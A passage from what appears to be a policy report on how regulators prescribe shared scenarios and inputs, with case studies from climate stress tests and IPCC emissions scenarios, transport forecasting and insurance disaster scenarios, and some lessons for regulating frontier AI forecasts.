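The three exercises described above were unaffected because they took place before the paper came out. Forvis Mazars' *NGFS phase V climate risk scenarios* lists tests by other supervisors, including those of Singapore, Hong Kong and Japan, and these also used earlier sets. The faulty estimate affected everyone who used the fifth set's physical damage figures during the 13 months before the retraction, but there is little sign that it distorted a major supervisory test. That was mostly luck, because if a supervisor had run a test in early 2025 with the latest scenarios, every bank would have started from the same wrong number, and comparing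 the banks would not have revealed it.

The scenarios' builders were also poorly placed to catch the error. All three researchers worked at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, which helps build the NGFS scenarios. This doesn't mean that anyone acted improperly, but an institute is probably not the best judge of whether its own researchers' work should become a worldwide standard. The NGFS has since set up an independent scientific advisory committee.

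The retraction did not show that the older, smaller estimates were right. Carbon Tracker had complained that even the new scenarios assumed too much economic growth in a much hotter world. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk* summarizes a report that puts the damage from 3°C of warming at 44 to 88 percent of output and recommends that the NGFS publish ranges instead of single figures. A range would make banks' results harder to compare, unless supervisors told every bank to run both ends, but users would be much less likely to mistake one disputed estimate for established fact.

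### Where the scenarios stand in late 2026

The NGFS planned to publish its next long-term scenarios, with a new method for estimating damage, at the end of 2026. The Fed left the network on 17 January 2025, so it will not help shape them as a member.

Some supervisors may soon attach more serious consequences to climate risk. *Central banks could use capital buffers to protect against climate risks* (De Meulemeester, 2026) reports that an updated guide for central banks suggests they could use capital buffers to protect banks against this risk. If supervisors set those buffers using banks' own projections, a bank whose estimate for a shared customer is a tenth of its competitor's can hold less capital for the same risk.

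## The emissions scenarios used in IPCC reports

Climate modelling centres have shared emissions scenarios since the early 1990s, although no regulator requires it. Modellers need scenarios because the future climate depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit, and a model of the atmosphere and oceans cannot predict that. The NGFS scenarios in the bank tests draw on the same family of emissions scenarios.

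The international Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) asks dozens of climate modelling centres to run the same experiments every six to eight years. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) explains that this lets researchers collect and compare the results. CMIP times its rounds to fit the IPCC's assessments, so a centre that wants its results included has good reason to take part.

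Full climate models take a lot of computing power to run, so each round has room for only a few scenarios. The last round had eight. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports that most centres ran them, especially the four with the highest priority. Whoever picks the scenarios can shape thousands of later studies, even without the power to require their use.

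A modelling centre does not have to hold more capital if it projects more warming, so it has little reason to game the scenarios. The problems have come from scenarios going out of date and readers mistaking one of them for a forecast.

### From IS92 to the newest set

The IPCC wrote the earliest scenario sets itself, in 1990 and 1992. The 1992 set, IS92, rested on fixed assumptions about things like energy supply, the income gap between rich and poor countries, and sulphur pollution. An evaluation in 1995 found that researchers' understanding of all three had changed significantly, and in 1996 the IPCC decided to write a new set.

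The *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* came out in 2000. It contained 40 scenarios in four families, each with its own storyline about how the world might develop, and one "marker" scenario represented each family. The work took four years, according to a workshop report by the IPCC (2005). Climate modellers could not wait that long, so in June 1998 the IPCC let them use preliminary versions it had not yet approved. Their results were ready for the 2001 assessment. In 2003, the IPCC decided that researchers would take too long to adopt new scenarios, so the 2007 assessment also used these scenarios, nine years after the first drafts.

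In April 2006, the IPCC decided to stop coordinating and approving new scenarios. It would only "catalyze" their production by others, according to *Towards new scenarios for analysis of emissions, climate change, impacts*, the report of a meeting it convened the following year. The result was the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), drawn from hundreds of existing scenarios. Each RCP specified the amounts of greenhouse gases and other pollutants in the atmosphere up to 2100. The number in its name is its radiative forcing in 2100, roughly the extra energy the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre. The RCPs ranged from RCP2.6 to RCP8.5 and were used in the IPCC's 2013 assessment.

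The RCPs did not specify what kind of society would produce these gases. The next set added five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), narratives that fix population, economic growth and the pace of technological change. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines a world that relies on fossil fuels to develop with a forcing of 8.5. Modelling teams finished these scenarios between 2015 and 2017, using historical data that ended in 2015. The climate centres completed their runs in 2020, and the IPCC published its assessment of the results in 2021, when several of the projected years had already passed. Researchers who study the effects on crops or cities had to start even later because they need the climate results first.

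The newest set, designed by a group within CMIP called ScenarioMIP, has seven scenarios with names such as High, Medium and Very Low. In Medium, governments keep the climate policies they had in 2025, and in High they roll them back. None of the seven describes a world that never had climate policy. The designers first met in June 2023, the first climate runs began in spring 2026, and the emissions data came out on 1 September. To limit the ageing problem, the teams matched their emissions to observations up to 2023 and kept them close to recent trends until 2025.

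All seven scenarios leave out the damage that warming would do to society. Other researchers will use the climate results to estimate that damage, so including it from the start would count it twice. High therefore describes an odd future in which warming of more than 3°C does no harm to the economy. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they consider High plausible only on that assumption.

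Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario from each of the last four sets through one simple climate model:

| Set | Who wrote it | From writing to use | Warming by 2100 in the highest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special Report scenarios | IPCC writing team | Drafts in 1998, assessments in 2001 and 2007 | 4.6°C |
| RCPs | Research teams, with an IPCC steering committee | Planned in 2007, highest published in 2011, assessment in 2013 | 4.9°C |
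| SSPs | Research teams | Finished in 2015–17, assessment in 2021 | 4.6°C |
| CMIP7 set | Research teams, through ScenarioMIP | Planned from 2023, data in 2026, for the next assessment | 3.3°C |

### Separating the climate from society

Before the RCPs, climate modellers had to wait while some researchers wrote assumptions about population and the economy and others turned these into emissions. In 2006 and 2007, the IPCC supported separating the climate modelling from this earlier work so that modellers could start quickly. They would run the four RCPs while other teams worked backwards to find population and economic assumptions that could produce them.

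The separation also saved computing time. Five social narratives and four climate pathways make 20 possible combinations, and each centre would have to do 20 climate runs if every combination needed its own. With the pathways kept separate, each centre does four, and someone studying food supply can pair any of them with whichever narrative fits. Not every pair makes sense, since few models could reach a forcing of 8.5 under the SSPs.

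It became harder to judge whether a pathway could happen, because it was no longer tied to a single set of assumptions about society. Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* that RCP8.5 originally had high population growth and low income growth, while SSP5-8.5 has the reverse.

Users could easily overlook that the RCPs assume different populations. Suppose a study finds that floods would threaten 600 million people under RCP8.5 and 300 million under RCP2.6, and it presents the difference as the benefit of climate policy. The first figure assumes a population of 12 billion and the second assumes 9 billion. If both assumed 9 billion, the first figure would be 450 million, so half of the apparent benefit comes from the smaller population. The official guidance for the RCPs warned against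 such comparisons, but Pielke and Ritchie (2020), in *Systemic Misuse of Scenarios in Climate Research and Assessment*, complained that researchers were making them anyway.

Earlier rounds of scenarios prescribed the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, but most runs in the newest round will prescribe emissions, and each model will calculate how much of the gas the land and oceans absorb. Suppose people emit 100 billion tonnes, and one model calculates that 40 billion stay in the air while another calculates 50 billion. This disagreement did not affect projected warming under the old method, because both models received the same concentration, but it will now widen the range of projections. Modelling centres will also run the Medium scenario the old way so that researchers can see how much of the wider range comes from the change.

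The earlier projections therefore agreed with each other more than the science justified. A regulator who mandates a common input can cause the same problem, because some of the disagreement this removes may reflect real uncertainty.

### The dispute over RCP8.5

When RCP8.5 came out in 2011, the world's carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30 percent in a decade and its coal use by nearly 50 percent. Rapid growth in coal seemed likely to continue. Even so, researchers had deliberately chosen a high scenario, at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. Detlef van Vuuren, who has helped design several generations of scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 was always meant as a "low-probability, high-risk scenario".

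Many people nevertheless came to call RCP8.5 "business as usual", as if emissions would follow it unless governments acted. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, attribute this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, blame the IPCC, which they say labelled RCP8.5 as the only business-as-usual scenario of the four. Having so few pathways probably made the mistake more likely. The literature contained many no-policy scenarios with lower emissions, but RCP8.5 was the only no-policy scenario among the standard four.

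In a 2017 paper, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi challenged RCP8.5's assumptions about coal. The scenario required coal use to grow about fivefold by 2100, which they thought exceptionally unlikely. In 2020, Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome. They also thought RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year, as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

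Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year. *"Worst case" CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*, a summary by their institute, Woodwell Climate, reports that total emissions since 2005 were within 1 percent of those in the scenario. They also found that it was the best match of the four RCPs up to 2050 under current and announced policies. They argued that the scenario's problems late in the century mattered less because most decisions about climate risk concern the next few decades.

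Comparing total emissions makes sense because warming depends mostly on the total, but a change of direction shows up slowly in the total. Suppose a scenario starts at 100 units of emissions and adds 2 units every year. Real emissions follow it for 12 years and then stop growing. After 15 years, the real total is still within 1 percent of the scenario's. If emissions stay flat for another 30 years, they will be about 35 percent below the scenario's level in the final year. The close match up to 2020 was therefore weak evidence about 2050, and the case for RCP8.5 depended mainly on the forecast of where policies would lead. That forecast looks too high so far, as McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have stayed closer to RCP4.5.

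Researchers kept using the high scenarios during the argument. In Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke and Ritchie reported that Google Scholar listed almost 7,200 papers from January 2020 to mid-June 2021 that used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 that used SSP5-8.5. They called the misuse of scenarios one of the most significant failures of scientific integrity so far this century. They compared it to a case in cancer research, in which scientists kept publishing studies of a supposed breast cancer cell line after others had shown that it came from skin cancer. *Climate Scenarios and Reality*, a reply in the same magazine, called Pielke and Ritchie "wildly off base".

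The charge seems too strong, because the search counted papers that used the scenarios, and a paper can use an extreme scenario correctly by describing it as extreme, whereas the wrong cell line has no legitimate use. But the numbers show how hard it is to get rid of a standard scenario once thousands of researchers have built on it.

Keeping the extreme scenario let researchers compare new results with those from earlier decades, because it was similar to the older scenarios. It also kept a large gap between the highest and lowest pathways, which made the effect of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation, much as a large dose makes a drug's effect easier to detect. These are good reasons to give climate modellers an extreme scenario, but they don't make it a sensible basis for deciding how high to build a sea wall.

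Pielke and Ritchie also found a mistake shared by all the standard no-policy scenarios, which assumed that coal would remain cheap and attractive. Even in the SSP narrative about sustainable growth, coal use without climate policy stayed above its current level until after 2080. They trace this assumption to 1980s reports of almost unlimited cheap coal in China and Siberia. The range of emissions in the no-policy scenarios lay almost entirely above the International Energy Agency's projections to 2040. So a user who tried several of these scenarios to be careful would still have missed the possibility that coal use would stop growing.

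### What happened to the high end

Van Vuuren and colleagues now consider the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Carbon dioxide emissions in their High scenario are 55 billion tonnes in 2100, compared with 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, and total emissions from 2024 onwards are about half as large. Warming in the High scenario still reaches 3.3°C by 2100, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. Hausfather estimates that it has around a 60 percent chance of passing 4°C by 2150.

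The lowest SSP scenario had also gone out of date, because its rapid fall in emissions from 2020 did not happen. Its replacement, Very Low, has almost three times the emissions between 2024 and 2100, and warming peaks at about 1.8°C before falling.

Part of the fall in the highest scenarios reflects real progress. Hausfather and colleagues find that RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming by 2100 than current policies imply. The average no-policy scenario in the IPCC's database gave about 3.5°C of warming, which is 0.7°C above the current path, and they credit policy and technology with that 0.7°C. The other 1°C is warming that was never likely, so anyone who had treated RCP8.5 as business as usual would give climate policy more than twice the credit it deserves.

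The mislabelling also did political damage. In May 2026, President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The committee had admitted no such thing, and RCP8.5 was not a forecast, but the accusation was easier to believe because many people had presented the scenario as one for years.

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities

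Pielke and Ritchie recount a dispute within the IPCC in the late 1990s over whether to attach probabilities to its new scenarios. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted probabilities because he said policy analysts needed them to judge how serious a danger was and would otherwise have to guess. Others on the writing team replied that nobody can know the odds of a social and economic future a century away, and that stating them would make the future look more predictable than it is.

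Despite Schneider's objections, the *Special Report* emphasized four scenarios and gave no probabilities, partly so that users would not pick a middle one and treat it as the most likely. Some environmental groups objected for a different reason. They feared that presenting all the scenarios as equally valid, including some in which emissions fell modestly without climate policy, would weaken the case for acting.

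Events have mostly supported Schneider's prediction about users. Without official guidance on likelihood, many decided that RCP8.5 was the expected future. A city might consider a $1 billion sea wall that would prevent $20 billion of damage, but only in the highest scenario. On average, the wall pays for itself if that scenario has more than a 5 percent chance. A planner who thinks the scenario is more likely than not will build the wall, while one who thinks the chance is 0.5 percent will not.

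Sarofim and colleagues combined 10,000 emissions projections with about 1,000 versions of a simple climate model. Radiative forcing exceeded 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100 in about 0.5 percent of cases. That share rose to about 7 percent by 2150 and 20 percent by 2300. They warn against assuming a 10 percent chance of exceeding the 90th percentile of published scenarios, because those scenarios were not designed to be equally likely.

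Their results also show why it matters what a probability refers to. The chance that people would emit more in 2100 than SSP5-8.5 assumes was only about 3 in 10,000. The chance of exceeding the scenario's forcing was much higher because warming might release extra methane or leave more carbon dioxide in the air. Critics of RCP8.5 mostly discussed whether people would burn as much coal as it assumed, but climate models used it as a concentration pathway, and the world could reach those concentrations with less coal.

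Sarofim and colleagues think such scenarios remain useful for studying unlikely disasters, the climate after 2100, and how damage increases with temperature. But their probabilities rest on experts' judgments about population, economic growth and emissions, and estimates of rare events are especially uncertain. Van Vuuren and colleagues say they left probabilities out of the newest set of scenarios because of this sort of subjectivity.

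They still make some judgments of likelihood. They define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, and warn users not to treat Medium as the most likely. This gives users a rough ranking without numbers, which seems a reasonable compromise. A similar statement in 2011 might have prevented much of the confusion over RCP8.5. The IPCC called the likelihood of such high emissions low in its sixth assessment, but by then RCP8.5 was about ten years old.

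### Who writes and checks the scenarios

The IPCC wrote the early sets of scenarios itself, and in 2007 its panel asked a steering committee to prepare the benchmark pathways that became the RCPs. The IPCC now says that it does not own the scenarios, and McSweeney and colleagues report that its comments on the newest set counted the same as any other reviewer's.

In practice, much of the control has passed to the teams that build integrated assessment models, the kind that also calculate emissions for the NGFS. When reviewers examined whether the lowest RCP was robust enough to use, they reported to these teams' consortium. The consortium would pass the finding to the IPCC's steering committee, which was expected to confirm it. A working group of the same consortium organized the planning, writing and vetting of the newest scenarios. It also organized the choice of each scenario's marker,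 the single version that climate centres will run.

The modellers have the necessary expertise, and an advisory group of about 80 people commented on a draft. There were also two open reviews. But as with the NGFS's damage estimate, the people who check the scenarios come largely from the community that writes them, so they may not catch a mistaken belief that the community shares, such as the one about coal.

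The seven markers come from seven different models. This spreads influence among more teams but makes the scenarios harder to compare, because they can differ in their models as well as their assumptions. The SSPs already had this problem. Emissions in SSP4-3.4 end the century below those in SSP1-1.9, although SSP4-3.4 has the higher forcing. Sarofim and colleagues attribute this to different teams having built the two scenario families on different assumptions. ScenarioMIP asked teams for several versions of each scenario so that researchers can check how much a scenario depends on the model that produced it. However, most runs of full climate models will use only the markers.

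For its sixth assessment, the IPCC also considered a much larger collection of scenarios that had never been run in full climate models. Researchers used simple climate models, calibrated to the full ones, to estimate how much warming each scenario would cause, and sorted the scenarios by the result. Simple models need little computing power, which makes it practical to look beyond a few official scenarios. But the collection is still not a representative sample of possible futures, because it contains only the scenarios that modelling teams chose to submit.

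Dividing the work among so many groups also left no one clearly responsible for withdrawing a scenario. Critics had questioned RCP8.5's coal assumptions by 2017, but its successor remained the highest standard scenario until the new set replaced it in 2026. In the meantime, it was nobody's job to tell thousands of users that the label "business as usual" was wrong.

### Updating scenarios without losing comparability

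Every update to the scenarios makes new results harder to compare with old ones. This was one reason the high end of the range stayed almost the same for three generations. The designers of the SSP scenarios explicitly wanted researchers to be able to compare SSP results with RCP results.

Van Vuuren and colleagues no longer use the scenarios to track how climate models change from one round to the next. They recommend a separate set of standard CMIP experiments for that, so the scenarios can be updated as the world changes. Under the old approach, the same scenarios had to serve as a fixed basis for comparing models and also describe the future, and their descriptions of the future became less accurate as they aged.

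A regulator could separate the two jobs in the same way for AI. It could keep one fixed test to show how models change over the years, and revise its assumptions about attackers and capabilities whenever the evidence changed. It would have to revise them far more often than every six to eight years.

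## Prescribed inputs in transport forecasting

A city seeking national funding for a tram line has much more to gain from predicting more passengers than a climate modelling centre has from projecting more warming. Governments therefore prescribe some of the inputs to transport forecasts. Transport also provides unusually good evidence of how accurate forecasts are, because anyone can count the people who use a line or road once it opens.

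The promoter, the body that proposes a project and seeks funding for it, usually hires the forecasters, who may feel pressure to produce a high number. Voulgaris (2019), in *Scaling the Summit*, interviewed 13 American transit professionals in 2016 and describes a bias that doesn't require dishonesty. Forecasters search the model for a mistake when a forecast is surprisingly low, but may accept one that is surprisingly high. Barr expects the same one-sided correction from banks that comment on the Fed's models.

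### The numbers a British promoter cannot choose

In Britain, promoters of transport projects follow the Department for Transport's Transport Analysis Guidance (TAG). They estimate a project's benefits in pounds and divide them by its cost to get a benefit-cost ratio. The department rates a ratio between 1.5 and 2 as medium value for money and one between 2 and 4 as high. Most of the benefit of a new road usually comes from the time drivers save, so the ratio depends on how many people will travel, how many minutes each will save and how much an hour of their time is worth.

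TAG fixes the value of an hour of travel time, along with figures for fuel consumption and other running costs. Under the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit M4 Forecasting and Uncertainty* (2025), promoters should not normally change these without very strong evidence. A promoter therefore can't improve its case simply by assuming that its own travellers' time is worth more.

The department also supplies the forecasts of growth in travel. Its National Trip End Model projects population, households and jobs, and from these the number of trips that will begin and end in each area. A promoter can include a planned housing estate beside its road in the forecast, but growth over the wider area still has to match the official total.

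Every promoter must then assess its project in a "core scenario", which combines official central projections of economic growth, population and fuel prices with the policies that the government has already committed to and funded. It leaves out other policies even if they seem likely. The department warns that the core scenario is one possible future among many and not a statistical average of them. It wants a core scenario so that it can compare projects, and the Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026) adds that having one prevents cherry-picking. In practice the core scenario still functions much like a forecast, because the department starts from the benefit-cost ratio in that scenario when it rates a project.

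Promoters have more freedom over local developments. They rate each nearby housing estate, business park or transport scheme as near certain, more than likely, reasonably foreseeable or hypothetical, and the first two groups normally go into the core scenario. A promoter who rates a 1,000-home estate as more than likely instead of reasonably foreseeable therefore forecasts more traffic near the new road. The department notes that a project's benefits can be extremely sensitive to these local assumptions.

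### Seven common scenarios, first compulsory and then optional

A single scenario can't show whether a project would still be worthwhile in a different future. In 2022 the Department for Transport published seven Common Analytical Scenarios to test this. Two vary the economy and the population, which reaches 85.4 million by 2050 in one and 67.9 million in the other. A third moves growth away from London and the south-east. The rest cover remote work and online shopping, self-driving vehicles, and two versions of a switch to electric cars. The department's *Common analytical scenarios data book* gives the detailed inputs.

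At first, every promoter had to consider all seven scenarios, at least qualitatively, in addition to any of its own. Promoters of larger projects were also expected to calculate results for the scenarios that mattered most to the decision. According to an earlier edition of the *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit*, prescribing the scenarios made the analysis cheaper for promoters and stopped them from presenting only favourable ones. It also let the department check how all its projects together would perform in the same future.

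Under the current edition, promoters may write their own national scenarios and must use the common scenarios only if they don't. The department left an instruction to use the common scenarios in one table of the May 2026 edition and corrected the wording in July.

Promoters who write their own scenarios must make them demanding by asking what would have to be true for the project to fall into the highest or the lowest value-for-money category. The Department for Transport also requires traffic growth in these scenarios to differ from growth in the core scenario by at least half in each direction. This rule is weak when growth in the core scenario is low. If traffic grows by 20 percent in the core scenario, the promoter must test growth of 10 and 30 percent. If it grows by only 4 percent, tests of 2 and 6 percent are enough, and those futures are nearly the same.

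An older formula, which promoters of smaller projects can still use, avoids this problem. For roads, the promoter multiplies 4 percent of starting-year traffic by the square root of the number of years ahead (up to 36), then adds the result to the core forecast for one test and subtracts it for another. Sixteen years ahead, the adjustment is 16 percent of starting-year traffic. If the core forecast is 4 percent growth over those sixteen years, the promoter would test a rise of 20 percent and a fall of 12 percent.

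In December 2025, the Department for Transport's *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (2025) announced that the latest update to the common scenarios would be the last in this format. Users had complained that the 2022 set was out of date, and the scenarios did not work for everyone. The remote-work scenario was especially outdated. It originally gave the lowest traffic of the seven, but it probably no longer does in models that start from post-pandemic traffic levels, so the department now advises promoters not to rely on it as their low case. After about three years, the department is moving away from common "what if" scenarios, but it intends to keep the core scenario as a common baseline, along with some form of high and low scenario.

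### What a fixed growth rate prevents

Suppose a bypass costs £100 million and saves 20,000 vehicles a day three minutes each. That comes to 365,000 hours a year, worth about £4.4 million at £12 an hour. If traffic grows by 1 percent a year, the benefits over 30 years total £152 million, ignoring the usual discount for benefits that arrive later, and the bypass gets a medium rating. A promoter free to assume 3 percent growth could report £208 million and get a high rating.

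A prescribed growth rate of 1 percent rules this out, but the promoter has other ways to reach the same rating:

| Promoter's assumptions | Benefits | Cost | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed growth of 1 percent | £152 million | £100 million | 1.52 |
| Growth of 3 percent, if allowed | £208 million | £100 million | 2.08 |
| Prescribed growth, four minutes saved | £203 million | £100 million | 2.03 |
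| Prescribed growth, lower cost estimate | £152 million | £75 million | 2.03 |

The promoter estimates the minutes saved with a computer model of the road network. If the modeller gives a junction on the old road too little capacity, the model will show the old road as slower than it would really be and overstate the time the bypass saves. An outsider would have to inspect the model closely to notice.

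The promoter can also choose what to compare the bypass with. Suppose a £10 million improvement to the old junctions would save drivers two of the three minutes. Building the bypass instead would then add only £51 million of benefits at an extra cost of £90 million. A promoter who leaves the cheaper option out of the study never has to report this comparison.

### How forecasts compared with results

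*Urban Rail Transit Projects* (Pickrell, 1990) examined forecasts for ten American transit projects from 1971 to 1987, including metros in Washington and Atlanta and automated people movers in Miami and Detroit. The errors were so large that officials might have chosen different projects with accurate forecasts. None of the ten reached more than 76 percent of its forecast ridership, even when the government checked again in 2007.

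The problem also occurred outside the United States. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005), in *How (in)accurate are demand forecasts in public works projects?*, compared forecasts with results for 210 projects in 14 countries. Nine out of ten rail forecasts were too high. The average overestimate was 106 percent, or 206 expected passengers for every 100 who came.

Half of the road forecasts in the same study were wrong by more than 20 percent, but the errors went both ways, and actual traffic was on average slightly higher than forecast. *Post-construction evaluation of traffic forecast accuracy* (2010) also found errors split almost evenly, with 47 percent in one direction and 49 percent in the other. If rail passenger numbers were merely hard to predict, rail forecasts should have been too low about as often as too high. The rail errors therefore look more like the result of optimism or pressure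 from promoters.

In a companion paper, *Inaccuracy in Traffic Forecasts*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2005) found no improvement over the 30 years they studied. American transit forecasts did improve later, according to the Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021). The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) helps pay for local transit lines, and it compared the results of four government studies, starting with Pickrell's:

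| Study | Projects with forecasts | Average share of forecast ridership achieved | Projects within 20 percent of forecast | Projects below 60 percent of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 10 | 42% | 0 | 7 |
| 2003 | 19 | 67% | 6 | 9 |
| 2007 | 18 | 72% | 6 | 7 |
| 2020 | 27 | 92% | 13 | 2 |

The real improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The earlier studies used forecasts of ridership 20 years ahead, while the 2020 study used forecasts for the year of opening, which are easier to get right. A rapid bus line in Cleveland carried 14,300 trips a day, close to its opening-year forecast of 13,500, but ridership would have to almost triple to reach its long-range forecast of 39,000.

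The average also gives a small bus line the same weight as a metro. Together, the projects in the 2020 study carried 83 percent of the trips forecast, partly because a metro extension towards Dulles airport carried 32,100 trips a day instead of 69,600. Voulgaris reports worse results for 15 rail projects completed from 2008 to 2011, whose forecasts exceeded ridership by an average of 48 percent. Still, four of the 15 carried more riders than forecast, which none of Pickrell's ten projects had done.

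### Why American forecasts improved

The FTA mostly standardized methods and checks, so its record provides little evidence about the effect of prescribing inputs. In 2003 it gave promoters a program, Summit, that calculated how much travel time a project would save. Summit also produced detailed reports on each ridership forecast, which exposed hidden mistakes in the forecasting models. A consultant told Voulgaris that earlier practice had been "bad to the point of being almost criminal or fraudulent". Congress made the agency drop the travel-time measure in 2012 because it was too complicated.

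Voulgaris cites a paper by David Schmitt that found a significant improvement among projects opened after 2007, when the first projects with forecasts made after Summit's release began to open. The timing supports the interviewees' account, but several other things changed in the same period. Forecasters had more completed projects to learn from, promoters had to survey passengers about where they were travelling, and FTA staff reviewed the forecasts. In its *Contractor Performance Assessment Report* (2007), the agency also began telling promoters about the quality of their contractors' forecasts, which gave consultants a reason to care about accuracy after they had been paid.

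In the 2020 study, 14 projects still missed their forecasts by more than 20 percent. Wrong assumptions about population and other demographics contributed to half of these misses, even though the forecasts typically looked only five to ten years ahead. The FTA could have prescribed the demographic projections, which might have prevented some of the misses, but any error in those projections would then have affected every forecast that used them.

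The FTA now requires promoters to forecast how many people would use the line under present conditions. This removes future population growth from the calculation, but it also makes a line built for a fast-growing suburb look less useful than it may turn out to be. It also offers promoters a ready-made model called STOPS, which the agency has calibrated against passenger counts on completed projects.

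It is hard to tell whether the improvement has continued. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Capital Investment Grants Program* that cost predictions had improved but that the pandemic made ridership predictions difficult to judge.

### When traffic stopped growing

A wrong assumption shared by many promoters can make many forecasts wrong at once. Highways England's *Post Opening Project Evaluation of Major Schemes* (2019) covers 85 road schemes in England that opened between 2002 and 2014. Traffic forecasts were within 15 percent of the actual post-opening figure for 59 percent of schemes, and forecasts were more often too high than too low. The most common reason for a high forecast was that expected traffic growth had not happened. This affected 21 schemes, many of them assessed before the economic downturn of 2008. Traffic in Great Britain had grown by 8 percent between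 2000 and 2007, but then fell and did not begin to recover until 2013.

Across 81 of the schemes, the time that drivers saved was worth about £23 billion, roughly 30 percent less than the £32.7 billion forecast. But in the 21 to 29 schemes with enough detail to check, the average saving of about three minutes per rush-hour journey matched the forecasts. Highways England therefore thinks the total probably fell short because traffic grew less than forecast, so fewer drivers benefited than expected.

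Promoters take growth rates largely from official projections, so many appraisals probably contained the same error, just as everyone who used the NGFS's physical damage figures relied on the same faulty estimate. Highways England does not separate the error in official figures from the error in local assumptions. But if a shared growth rate inflates every road's benefits by the same proportion, the government will rank the roads correctly but build too many. A road with a reported benefit-cost ratio of 2.1 would have an actual ratio of about 1.5 if its benefits were 30 percent below forecast.

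An error in the growth rate shared by all schemes can also change the schemes' ranking, because delays on a congested road rise faster than traffic does. A growth rate that is too high therefore exaggerates the benefits of relieving a busy road more than those of improving a quiet one. The 85 schemes were still good value overall, with about £3 of benefits for every £1 spent.

A more recent set of roads seems to have done much worse. *‘Smart’ motorway reports expose costly failure*, by the campaign group Transport Action Network, summarizes official evaluations of 16 "smart" motorways, which use technology to manage traffic. It reports that they delivered less than £2 billion of a predicted £10 billion in benefits. The group opposes such schemes and doesn't break down the causes of the shortfall, but prescribed inputs do not seem to have prevented very large errors.

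National Highways, the successor to Highways England, now tries to separate the effect of a road from changes in traffic that would have happened anyway. Under its *Major Enhancements evaluation approach* (2026), evaluators return about three years after opening and estimate what conditions would have been without the project. They compare the estimated journey times with the promoter's forecast without the project, and the actual times with its forecast with the project. This can show whether the promoter misjudged the road's effect or the conditions around it.

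### Correcting forecasts with past results

TAG also corrects for optimism, whatever its cause. Promoters add an "optimism bias uplift" to their cost estimates, a percentage based on how far similar past projects went over budget. They should also adjust benefits where over-optimism is likely. The method behind the uplifts is called reference class forecasting. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

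Suppose ten past tunnels went over budget by 0, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40, 60 and 100 percent. A 40 percent uplift would have covered eight of them. If the promoter of a new tunnel estimates £200 million, the government assumes £280 million and accepts roughly a one in five chance that the tunnel will cost more. The government doesn't need to know whether the earlier promoters were dishonest, careless or unlucky.

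An uplift corrects the average estimate but does not make different promoters' estimates comparable. Suppose two identical tunnels will each cost £280 million. A careful promoter estimates £280 million, which becomes £392 million after the uplift. A careless one estimates £200 million, which becomes £280 million. The careful promoter's tunnel now appears £112 million more expensive, even though its original estimate was correct. Promoters who know the uplift in advance also have a reason to lower their first estimates, and if enough do, overruns will grow and the government will need a larger uplift next time.

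The method needs past forecasts, results measured in the same units, and enough similar cases. US law requires recipients of the largest transit grants to compare their forecasts with results two years after opening, and the FTA has now reviewed 81 projects. Frontier AI has no comparable record for severe harms such as biological attacks.

The absence of an attack is also weak evidence that a forecast was right. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophic attack at 1 in 1,000 per year, but the true figure is 1 in 50. The chance of ten years passing without one is still 82 percent (0.98^10 ≈ 0.82), and the developer's estimate would then look fine. A new tunnel is much like the last one, but a new model may be able to do things that no earlier model could, so past results may also be a poor guide to new models.

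Regulators can check some AI forecasts sooner, such as EU code signatories' forecasts of when their models will reach the next capability tier. If a developer's models repeatedly reached the next tier in half the forecast time, the AI Office could halve the developer's next estimate without knowing why the earlier ones were wrong.

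## Scenarios prescribed to insurers, and a proposal to copy them for AI

Insurers can predict next year's car accidents from millions of past claims, but, like AI developers, they have no such record for the worst disasters, such as a terrorist attack that disables a cloud computing provider. Lloyd's of London and the US Treasury therefore describe hypothetical disasters and require insurers to estimate what they would cost. Three researchers want the US government to do the same for AI catastrophes.

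### Lloyd's: shared disasters and private ones

Lloyd's is a marketplace where many separate businesses, called syndicates, sell insurance. One danger is that they all insure property in the same places without realizing it. Lloyd's *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)* describes three groups of scenarios for 2026 that help Lloyd's check for this.

Every syndicate must estimate its losses from the first group, which includes a Florida windstorm, a Japanese earthquake, a British flood, terrorism and cyber risks. One scenario has two storms hit the Atlantic coast in a row, because Lloyd's has learned that several catastrophes can happen in one year. Each syndicate must also define two events that could cause material losses the other scenarios don't cover. The third group consists of specialist events such as an aviation collision, which a syndicate reports only if it estimates that its losses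 would exceed a threshold.

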